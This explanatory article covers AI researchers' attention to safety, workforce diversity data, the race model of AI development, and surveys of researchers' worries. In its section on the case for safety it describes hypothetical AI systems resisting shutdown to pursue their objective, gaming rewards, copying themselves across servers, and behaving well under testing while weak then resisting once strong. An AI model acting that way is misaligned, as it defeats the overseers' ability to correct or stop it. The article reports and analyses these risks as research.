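# Whether AI researchers' attention to safety and the diversity of their teams affect how advanced AI is built

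## Who builds advanced AI and how many of them work on safety

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that tries to make machines do things that people use intelligence to do, such as translating a text, writing a program or reading an X-ray. Most of today's leading systems are neural networks, programs that learn from very large collections of examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Companies build nearly all of these systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to universities. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and Alibaba for 11. Some of these companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary and some are much more demanding.

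People often make two claims about those who build advanced AI. The first is that they must treat safety as a central concern to keep the systems from doing serious harm. The second is that teams from a narrow part of society overlook risks and make worse decisions. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, since a laboratory of thirty men from the same university could still spend half its budget on safety.

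*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) covers both safety and the make-up of the AI workforce. It reviews research up to January 2023, following a list of problems that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the technologist James Manyika drew up for AI2050, a $125 million funding programme. Two of the ten problems concern safety: preventing harm from systems that fail or perform badly, and keeping highly capable systems to the goals that people have for them. The make-up of the workforce is only a heading under the sixth problem, which concerns wider participation in AI development.

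Leech and colleagues briefly mention researchers' attitudes when discussing the two safety problems. They describe a strong safety culture among developers and users as part of one layer of protection, and list a strong understanding of the risk among AI researchers as one condition for the wide adoption of safer methods. They are more guarded about diversity, warning that better representation may not improve the product for the groups concerned, and that a team well balanced by gender and race can still build technology that does nothing to make access more equal.

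### What counts as safety work

Safety attention is the share of researchers' concern, time, staff and computing power that goes to preventing harm from the systems they build. AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems, but many researchers use the term only for work on severe harm from highly capable systems, such as a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon or escapes human control. Existential risk, the most extreme case, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the technical work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

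AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, privacy and other social effects of AI, such as a hiring program marking down women. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. According to Leech and colleagues, most of the effort and money goes to capabilities research and practical applications, which they call "the accelerator pedal".

Leech and colleagues also describe the researchers who study different AI risks as overlapping in personnel, methods and goals, but counts of papers suggest that the overlap is small. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) matches papers against two hand-made lists of keywords, 114 typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, and uses a language model (a system trained to read and produce text) to remove accidental matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remain, 44.6% contain only safety keywords, 45.9%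 only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both. The method probably overstates the gap, since two researchers can study the same fault in the same system and use different words for it. Even so, a figure for "safety" that leaves out ethics will miss about half of the research on harm from AI.

### Safety's share of research papers

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which reject most submissions, so the accepted papers give a rough picture of what the field works on. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. The first pass put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, the reliability and explanation of ordinary systems, or none of these. Safety meant aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, while ethics included discrimination and privacy.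 The second pass removed papers in which the concern was only a side note.

Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of accepted papers) in 2020 to 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Their number grew 38-fold but their share only about 13-fold, because the conferences almost tripled in size. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and safety papers first outnumbered them in 2025. Silva left out 2026 because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings.

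To check a language model's sorting of the papers, Silva ran samples through a second model from a different developer. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, and 85% of the time on whether the concern was more than a side note. After correcting for chance agreement, the score on the second question is a middling 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. Human review supported the first model in 29 of 34 disagreements on that question. The steep rise is therefore very likely real, though the exact percentages may be off by a point or two.

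How safety is defined affects the results much more than how papers are sorted. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched titles and abstracts at four of the same groups of conferences for keywords, and counted discrimination, hate speech, false information and harmful content as safety topics alongside weapons and cyberattacks. By this broader definition, safety's share of papers rose from about 9% in 2022 to about 12% in 2025. The 2025 figure is close to the 10.6% from combining Silva's safety and ethics papers at the technical conferences. But growth was much slower under the broader definition, at a third in three years, compared with a quadrupling in two years under the narrow one. Claims that safety research has exploded therefore refer to the narrow definition.

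A safety paper also may not be evidence of concern for safety. Silva found no mention of any harm, whether to people or from a model's behaviour, in 37% of the safety abstracts. Many of these papers presumably study how models work inside, which can interest a researcher who has no particular worry about the consequences. Some of the growth could also come from researchers applying a now-fashionable label to work they would once have called something else. The paper count measures topics, so it is weak evidence of what researchers think and weaker evidence of what happens in companies that do not publish. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their most resource-intensive models, so there is no reason to assume that conference papers reflect how those companies divide their staff.

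### How many people do it full time

Most head counts come from organisations that want more people to work on AI safety. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that encourages people to enter the field, puts the number working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for the same charity in February 2026, Qureshi (2026) gave a higher figure of a few thousand. Qureshi counts a broader group, people who focus on "the most important challenges from AI", including the danger that a small group uses AI to take power over everybody else, so the two figures don't show that the field doubled or tripled within a year.

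There is no good figure for the whole AI workforce against which to compare the number of safety workers. Stanford HAI reports 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025. Three thousand safety workers would be equal to 1.4% of that number, and one thousand to less than 0.5%. The comparison is crude because the safety workers live all over the world and some of them write policy, not software, while many of the authors and inventors apply AI to medicine or engineering and play no part in building the most capable models.

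The share of people counted as working on safety, around 1%, is much lower than safety's 6.4% share of papers. Part-time work probably explains much of the difference. A university researcher who writes one paper on alignment and four on other subjects adds to the paper count but not to the head count, which also leaves out a company engineer who spends Fridays testing for dangerous behaviour. Counts of full-time workers also tend to miss people whose employer doesn't have safety in its name or mission. Dedicated specialists are few by any of these measures, while the number of people who do some safety work is several times larger but not known exactly.

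### The make-up of the workforce

Diversity within a team can be demographic (differences in gender, ethnicity, age or nationality), job-related (differences in function, professional background or length of service) or cognitive (differences in knowledge, values or ways of thinking). Because cognitive differences are hard to observe, some studies use education as a stand-in. Diversity may matter for safety partly because of correlated errors, which are mistakes that several people or models tend to make together, so that averaging their judgments does not remove them. For example, if five engineers all grew up speaking standard English, a sixth with the same background is unlikely to notice that a speech system fails on other dialects.

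Researchers who study teams usually report the link between diversity and results as a correlation (r), which ranges from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. Squaring r gives the share of variation they have in common, which is 1% for a correlation of 0.1 and 9% for a correlation of 0.3.

The data on gender are fairly good. Stanford HAI uses data from the firm Zeki, which identifies people by what they have produced (research, datasets, new models) in about twenty countries, not including China. Women made up about 28% of these authors and inventors in the United States in 2025. The share was highest in Saudi Arabia, at 32.3%, and below 20% in Brazil, South Korea and Japan. It has hardly changed in almost every country since 2010, although the number of people in the field has grown enormously.

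Leech and colleagues cite a lower figure, from LinkedIn, of 22% of AI professionals. The two percentages do not contradict each other. The LinkedIn figure is based on members' profiles, so it includes people who use or sell AI at work and never publish anything. It is also global and several years older. Neither percentage describes new hires, among whom a change in recruitment would show first.

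The pool of qualified candidates partly explains a figure of around a quarter. Much professional AI research in North America requires a doctorate, and women are fewer than 25% of computer scientists who hold one, according to Leech and colleagues. An employer who recruited fairly from that pool would still end up with a team that was about three-quarters male. The pool itself can still be unfair, and Leech and colleagues cite a European report that lists gender stereotypes in education, sexual harassment and poor access to funding among the barriers that keep women out.

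Data on ethnicity are much more limited. Fewer than 2% of the same North American computer scientists with doctorates are Black or African American. Leech and colleagues found that Black employees make up 5% of Google's workforce and 7% of Microsoft's, with possibly lower shares in senior posts. These figures include sales and legal staff, so outsiders can't use them to work out who is on the teams that train models. Most AI practitioners work for private companies, and Leech and colleagues complain that those companies release too few statistics to give a a complete account. Silva describes research and policy associated with diversity, equity and inclusion as under attack, which does not encourage companies to release more.

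These workforce figures also leave out people who shape a system without designing it. Companies pay raters to judge whether a system's output is acceptable, and they employ or invite testers for red-teaming, which means trying to make an AI system behave harmfully to find its faults. A company's raters could be much more diverse than its research team, or much less.

An American AI team may well be diverse by nationality but lopsided by gender. Leech and colleagues report that 59% of leading AI researchers, defined as those who published at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, worked in the United States and another 20% in China and Europe. Many of the people working in these places came from elsewhere. In 2021, 69% of the computer-science doctorates in a survey of North American universities went to students from abroad. Because a team can be diverse by nationality and not by gender, a study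 that finds an effect of one kind of diversity provides little evidence about the other. The mix of nationalities may also soon narrow, since Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

The people who build AI look fairly uniform in education, the usual proxy for cognitive diversity. Stanford HAI reports that 42% of American AI authors and inventors hold a doctorate and another 34% hold a master's degree. In Britain, just over half hold a doctorate.

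A comparison between China and the United States hints at a connection between who does AI research and what they study. Leech and colleagues report that China publishes twice as much AI research as the United States, but produces only 1% of the world's research on social bias in AI, against 48% for the United States. China produces 58% of the research on one method of recognising objects in images, a key ingredient of automated surveillance, while the United States produces 11%. Differences between the researchers could explain these figures, but so could differences in the two countries' laws, in what their governments fund or in what is safe to publish.

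## The argument that safety must be central to building AGI

The claim that AI developers must treat safety as a central concern comes from an argument about machines more capable than today's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a long version of it in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made another in *Human Compatible* (2019). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, so it goes beyond AGI. In outline, the argument has four premises:

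1. Very capable AI systems may pursue goals other than those their developers intended.
2. Some of the resulting failures would be impossible to undo.
3. Safety is hard to add once a system exists.
4. Developers do not bear the full cost of a failure.

The argument concludes that developers should make safety part of the work from the beginning. It assumes that people couldn't repair every failure, so developers can't rely on learning from accidents as aircraft makers have. It also assumes that safety would be hard to add later, and that developers wouldn't pay for all the harm they caused, so self-interest might not make them careful enough. The argument doesn't require AGI to be near or disaster to be likely, but the chance of disaster must be large enough to justify the precautions.

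### The case for each premise

The worry about unintended goals starts with how programmers define success. The usual approach, which Russell (2022) calls the standard model in *If We Succeed*, is to give a machine a fixed objective and have it look for the best way to achieve it. This works well for chess, where winning is all that matters. Outside games, nobody can write down everything that people care about. A program meant to shorten a hospital's waiting list could do so by striking patients off it.

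While such a program is weak, somebody notices and corrects it. A much more capable program would find shortcuts that nobody had thought of. Preventing the correction would also help it achieve its objective, because it can't do so once somebody has switched it off. Russell stresses that a very competent machine with a badly specified objective is enough for this to happen, even if the machine never becomes conscious or invents goals of its own.

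*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024) describes two ways this could happen with current training methods. Developers often train a system with a reward, which is a score for good behaviour. The score rarely captures everything they want, so the system may learn to raise it in ways they did not intend. The training examples also never cover every situation, so a system that behaves well in training may pursue something undesirable in a new setting. Russell is one of the paper's 25 authors, so it is not independent support for his essay.

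Some critics of *Human Compatible* doubted that a really intelligent machine would make such mistakes. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in 2019 that general intelligence requires common sense and social judgment, which would stop a machine from doing something monstrous in pursuit of a narrow objective. She may well be right that a highly capable system would understand what people want. But a system could understand what people want without acting on it, just as a fraudster understands that his victims want to keep their money. Whether training produces a system that acts on its understanding is an open question, and the premise requires only that it be open.

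The premise about irreversible failures concerns whether people could still correct the first mistake more than how large that mistake is. Bengio and colleagues point out that computer worms have long been able to spread and avoid detection. A capable AI system could copy itself across servers in many countries, acquire money and win people's trust. They also describe a slower way to lose control, which doesn't require an AI system to plot. As AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, organisations that pay people to check the systems' decisions lose out to those that don't. Companies, governments and armies then hand over one important role after another until they can't easily take them back.

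Nobody has observed a permanent loss of control, so this premise depends on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which world leaders commissioned after a summit in Britain in 2023, acknowledges high uncertainty about the risks of the most advanced AI. Bengio chairs the report, so it too comes partly from the same group of researchers.

Bengio and colleagues give two main reasons why safety is hard to add later. First, safety problems are unlikely to disappear as systems become more capable, because some kinds of reliability in new situations improve with a model's size while others stay the same or get worse. Second, testing a finished system can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule one out, since the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. A system might also behave differently when it is being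 tested. Bostrom had already described an extreme case in *Superintelligence*, where a machine cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to resist.

Russell gives a more fundamental reason. If the standard model is a mistake, researchers will have to rebuild search, planning, game playing and machine learning without assuming a fixed, known objective. That would take years, and a company already running a dangerous system would not have that much time.

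But developers do add some safety late. They usually train a language model on an enormous amount of text first, then train it to refuse dangerous requests. This helps, so the premise is false if it means that no safety can be added at the end. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that late training improves behaviour in the situations developers think to test, and that they have no reliable way to check the rest.

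The premise about costs rests on ordinary economics. A company can lose no more than it owns, while the harm from a serious failure could be far greater and fall mostly on people who never bought its product. Bengio and colleagues warn of companies and governments "reaping the rewards of AI development while leaving society to deal with the consequences". Russell is slightly more hopeful. He expects economic incentives to favour strict standards early on, because one firm's failure would damage the whole industry. Firms would then share an interest in safety, but each would still do best if its competitors were careful and it was not.

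### Why one careful developer may not be enough

A company full of researchers worried about safety could still build an unsafe system if it was in a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses such a race with a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

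For example, a leader with a capability of 0.8 might face a rival with 0.6. If the rival takes no precautions, it scores 0.6. The leader scores 0.8 − *s*, where *s* is its safety level, so it wins only if *s* is below 0.2. Even just under that limit, the chance of disaster is about 80%. The leader would prefer to be more careful, but then it would lose to the rival.

How much the rival is willing to cut its precautions depends on a quantity called enmity, written *e*. On a scale where a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, it values another team's success at 1 − *e*. With an enmity of 1, as in the example above, losing is as bad as a disaster, so the rival has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution.

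With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can set its safety as high as 0.4 and still win. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would give it less than a 20% chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, there is a 40% chance of a success that it values half as much as its own, which is worth 0.2. The rival therefore gains nothing by cutting its safety, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. When every team knows every other team's capability, the general rule is that the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the winner takes full precautions only if the enmity is 0.2 or less.

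Every team in this model considers disaster the worst possible outcome, or equal worst, yet may still cut its precautions almost to nothing. More concern does help if all teams share it. A team that fears disaster much more than losing has low enmity by definition, and when all teams have low enmity, they can all be careful.

Concern helps much less when only one team has it. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the calculation is also easy for two teams with different enmities. Suppose that the leader, with its capability of 0.8, doesn't mind who wins, while the rival still has an enmity of 1. Whenever the leader's safety is above 0.2, the rival can win by being less careful. The leader doesn't want a less careful winner, so it reduces its own precautions to stay ahead, and the rival responds by reducing its precautions again. They stop when the rival's safety is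 0 and the leader's is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster even though the leader has no enmity.

The model also gives average risks over all the capabilities the teams might have. The following figures come from putting values into Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all teams know all capabilities |
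|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the outcome worse in every column. Knowing rivals' progress is dangerous too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take less care over safety. This conflicts only in part with the usual call for AI companies to be open. The model covers only information about who is ahead, whereas most calls for openness also ask for information about safety measures and accidents, which could build trust and so lower the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues themselves recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

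The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a real company's capability or enmity on these scales. The paper acknowledges that its model omits imprecise information about capabilities, differences in enmity between teams, and uncertainty about how safe a system is. The model also leaves out courts, regulators, customers who avoid unsafe products, and the damage to the whole industry that Russell describes. It assumes that every precaution slows a team down and that losing teams do no harm. The model does show how a race can cancel out one team's good intentions, and this result requires only that teams can gain ground by being less careful.

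### AI as a normal technology

The most developed objection is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which transformed society over decades while people and institutions adapted. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more of human work to consist of controlling AI.

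In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they worry less about the speed of development. Both the benefits and the risks of AI arise when people deploy it. A new ability in the laboratory affects society only after a long chain of events, and people can step in at many points along it. For example, a bank can refuse to let an AI system move money without approval, however clever the system is. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that doing so does not look particularly hard. They favour resilience, meaning institutions that can adapt quickly to unpredicted harms, over trying to prevent every harm in advance.

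If they are right, the premise that safety is hard to add later is largely wrong, because much of the safety would come from outside the system. Irreversible failures would also be less likely, since many people would have a chance to stop a mistake before it became a catastrophe. Society would still need safety work, but banks, hospitals and regulators would do more of it, and the researchers who build the models would do less.

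The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, takes nearly the opposite view. It published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI development speeds up dramatically once AI systems automate AI research. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and so on. The group expects this to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that exceed any limits Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

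The two sides nonetheless agreed in a joint statement, published in Asterisk in late 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that alignment is unsolved and that research on it deserves funding. They expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss, and they want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned. They also agreed that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can do but faster and more cheaply, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it that soon. They also think that other controls will help where alignment fails, while the *AI 2027* authors expect those controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

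Narayanan and Kapoor accept that systems may pursue the wrong goals, but reject the step from there to catastrophe. In 2026 Narayanan was more specific about what could change his mind. His keynote at a machine-learning conference, printed in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), defends the framework "unless and until" there is a sharp break such as recursive self-improvement. He wrote that a chart published by the AI company Anthropic about the automation of its own research did not imply that such a break was close. He added that staying in control depends on the process needing people at some points. A closed loop with no people in it could end that control, and he thinks regulating such loops would be better than limiting computing power. In an interview with Mounk the same year, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he called existential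 threats a valid thing to worry about and welcomed research on them.

This is a considerable concession, because a closed loop would run inside an AI company, and the hospitals and banks that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on would see only the results. A company that uses a model to design the next one has in effect deployed it, long before any customer has access. Their objection is therefore convincing for products that spread slowly through the economy, but much weaker for AI systems that do AI research, where the developers may be the only people able to step in.

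### Doubts about language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has argued for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. In his view, a system that learns mainly by predicting text learns too little about how the physical world works and can't plan well in it. If he is right, AGI needs an invention that nobody has made yet. Much of today's safety research could then be wasted, because it studies language models, which would never become dangerous in the way the argument describes.

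However, language models don't appear in any of the four premises. Russell held a similar view in 2022. He called language models brittle and thought it too optimistic to expect AGI from more data and computing power alone. He expected the field to return to logic and probability, but still thought the control problem was urgent. Nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come or how long the safety research will take, so the need for a breakthrough is a poor reason to delay that research.

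Russell's argument has held up better than his low opinion of language models. By late 2025 even Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing tests within a few years. They doubted, however, that this would make the systems good at real jobs, or that larger language models would become strong AGI. LeCun's objection is more useful as advice on which safety research to fund. Knowledge of how one type of network works internally might be useless for its successor, but outside audits and strict conditions for release would apply to any system.

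### The cost of waiting

Precautions take time, and people who could have benefited from AI may suffer or die in the meantime. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an article in the online magazine Persuasion, replies to a proposal for an international ban on superintelligence. It accepts that somebody could use AI to design a deadly virus, but points out that the same AI could help develop a vaccine against it, or even one that also works against natural viruses. Asteroids, runaway climate change and the collapse of food supplies also threaten humanity, and slowing AI down might deprive people of the tools to deal with them.

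Russell estimates how much is at stake by imagining that general-purpose AI gives everyone on Earth a standard of living that would be comfortable in a rich country. World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. Discounting future income at 5% a year, he values the gain at $13,500 trillion, or $9,400 trillion if the technology takes ten years to spread.

At that discount rate, every year of delay reduces the value by almost 5%, or about $640 trillion. If a disaster would wipe out the whole gain, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of disaster by about 5 percentage points. A ten-year delay reduces the value by 39%, so it would have to lower the risk by about 39 percentage points. Delays of this length have been proposed. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project suggested in July 2026 that the world put off superintelligence until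 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, had said in late 2025 that he thought strong AGI was about as likely as not by 2030.

These calculations leave out a great deal, such as the lives a disaster would end and the lives earlier medical progress would save. They also depend heavily on the discount rate. At 1% a year, a ten-year delay loses less than a tenth of the value. But the comparison suggests that a short delay is easy to justify, even for someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely, and that justifying a long one requires a much more pessimistic view of the risk.

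Developers can also make safety central without stopping entirely. They can hold back the next model while people keep using existing systems, including for work on vaccines. The *Persuasion* article itself calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems, so it objects more to a ban than to caution.

### Present harms and research with two uses

Critics also complain that the argument draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. A lawyer or an engineer can do something now for a woman whom a hiring program has marked down, while nobody can be sure that a superintelligence will ever exist. Money, researchers and politicians' time are limited, and companies may find it more comfortable to discuss a distant catastrophe than the products they sell today.

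Bengio and colleagues reply that addressing present and future harms is "not a question of either/or", since the two often have similar causes and remedies. This is partly true. A system that pursues a crude score at people's expense is a problem at any level of capability, and giving outside auditors the right to inspect models would help against both discrimination and loss of control. But checking whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon does nothing to protect job applicants from discrimination, so there is sometimes a choice to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, narrowed its scope to emerging risks at the frontier, partly to complement other bodies such as a United Nations panel. This division of labour is reasonable only if the other bodies also get enough money and attention.

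Another difficulty is that safety research can make AI more powerful. Researchers began training models on people's judgments of the models' answers partly to make them do what users want, but this also produced pleasant, useful chatbots that attracted customers and investment. Russell's proposals could have the same effect, since a machine that is better at working out what people want is a better product. People who join safety teams to slow a dangerous AI race might therefore speed it up.

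In the race model, a discovery's effect on risk depends on which team benefits. If it adds 0.1 to the capability of both teams in the earlier example, the lead is still 0.2 and the risk stays the same. If only the leader benefits, the lead grows to 0.3 and the leader can be more careful. If only the rival benefits, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises. The model doesn't include time, so it leaves out the main worry, that everybody reaches dangerous capabilities sooner and has less time to prepare.

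This is a reason to choose projects carefully. Bengio and colleagues want better methods for detecting dangerous abilities and for judging whether a system is inclined to use them. Such work probably adds less to a model's power than work that makes it more helpful. Every safety project has some use for improving capabilities, since even a test for hacking skills shows a developer how good its model is at hacking. But work aimed only at capabilities is already well funded, so it would continue even if safety-minded researchers gave up every project with such a use, while much of the safety work would stop.

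### What "central" could mean

People who agree that safety must be central may mean quite different things by it, the simplest of which is a share of the budget. Bengio and colleagues call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, a share they describe as comparable to the funding for capabilities. They do not calculate the figure, so it is better read as a statement of priority than as an estimate of what safety costs. It is ambitious, since safety and ethics together account for only about a tenth of the papers at technical conferences by Silva's count.

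A company can easily announce that it will spend a share of its budget on safety, and can fairly easily fake that share by relabeling existing work on reliability or customer complaints as safety. Funding research also does not oblige anyone to act on the results. A company could spend a third of its budget on safety research, find that its model is dangerous, and still release it on schedule.

"Central" could also mean that a system must meet a safety condition before anybody may use it. Bengio and colleagues want developers of the most powerful systems to carry the burden of proof. They would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system will stay within acceptable limits, as companies already do for aircraft and medical devices. Governments would set the limits and employ experts to examine the case. Until laws require this, companies would make "if-then"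 commitments, stating what they will do if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability.

This has an advantage in a race if it applies to everyone, but a team that adopted it alone would lose. In the example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, suppose a regulator makes both teams take precautions of at least 0.5. The rival's best score is now 0.1, so the leader can raise its safety to almost 0.7 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from about 80% to about 30%.

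It is hard to know whether a system has met the condition, since tests can't prove that a dangerous ability is absent. A rule that applies only at release would also miss a dangerous system that a company uses in its own research. Bengio and colleagues therefore want outside auditors to have access from the start of a model's development, and governments to have the power to halt that development.

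In the most demanding sense of "central", safety is part of the definition of success. Engineers treat a bridge's ability to stand as a basic requirement rather than an extra feature, and Russell wants safety treated the same way in AI. In slides for a 2019 talk, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) put online, he wrote, "It isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI." He proposes replacing machines that pursue a fixed objective with machines that try to do what people want, but start out unsure what that is and learn it from people's behaviour.

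A small example shows why the uncertainty helps. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot lets the owner decide, and she knows what she wants, she will allow the plan when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad. That has an expected value of 6, so the robot does best by letting her decide. A robot that was certain about the plan would gain nothing by doing so.

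The result is weaker if the owner makes mistakes. Russell lists many unsolved problems, including how a machine should weigh the wishes of different people and how to stop it from changing those wishes to make them easier to satisfy. His definition would also be hard for outsiders to check, because a laboratory that had fully adopted it might have no separate safety budget or team, and on paper it would look much like a laboratory that had never considered safety.

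## What AI researchers worry about

The argument for making safety central comes from a fairly small group of well-known scientists and philosophers. Surveys seem to conflict on how many AI researchers share their concern. About 3% of researchers name human extinction or a similar catastrophe as their biggest worry about AI, but half put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

### The greatest worry

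The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?*, in which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London report what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They took names from 43,325 AI papers posted to an online archive since January 2020, emailed 99,516 of the authors, and kept the survey open for a month from 20 June 2024.

The reported response rate was 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3% finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those emailed. Among these 4,260 people, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and 81% were men. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China.

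One question asked for the respondent's single greatest worry about AI and left an empty box. The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, putting an answer into as many as three if it mentioned several things. These are some of the categories:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as crime | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
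| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The answers fit that view quite well. Nearly a quarter mention misuse, from deliberate harm to blind trust in a system's output. One respondent in the malicious-use category was worried about what people would do with much less intelligent machines, not about a superintelligent one going rogue.

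However, worries about highly capable systems are spread across five categories: existential risk, alignment, advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment, meaning a loss of human control or purpose (1.0%). For example, an answer warning that AGI is approaching and that "we are not ready in terms of safety" counts under safety, not existential risk. Together the five categories come to 12%, or a little less if some answers fell into more than one. That makes these worries about half as common as worries about misuse, so the 3% is a low estimate of how many researchers worry about highly capable systems.

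Most respondents were also optimistic. Only 9% thought the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, and 87% thought the benefits were greater or the two were about equal. In a 2023 survey of the British public, 28% thought the risks were greater. Respondents and the public agreed much more about particular harms. When they chose from a list, both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top.

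### The chance of catastrophe

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences to estimate probabilities. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at any of five major conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

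In response to the best-known question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Leaders of organisations that work on existential risk tend to give higher figures.

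Researchers probably became slightly more worried in the year after the 2023 survey. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose much less, from 16.2% (quoted in Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). People like round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 already gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on how the question was asked.

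O'Donovan and colleagues criticize this kind of survey. They point out that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk, and argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could see into the future and hides how unsure they are. AI Impacts' own survey supports the second criticism. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2098. The two events are so similar that nobody with a firm forecast should put them 56 years apart. A 10% chance of catastrophe should therefore be read as a rough sign that researchers consider it a real possibility.

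AI Impacts has also faced doubts about who answers its survey. The organisers write in their *FAQ* on its methods that people underrate the survey because of misunderstandings. Sandkühler and colleagues checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely to answer the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents, and found similar response rates in most groups. This makes it less likely that one country or branch of AI distorted the result, but it doesn't rule out that worried researchers in every group were more likely to answer.

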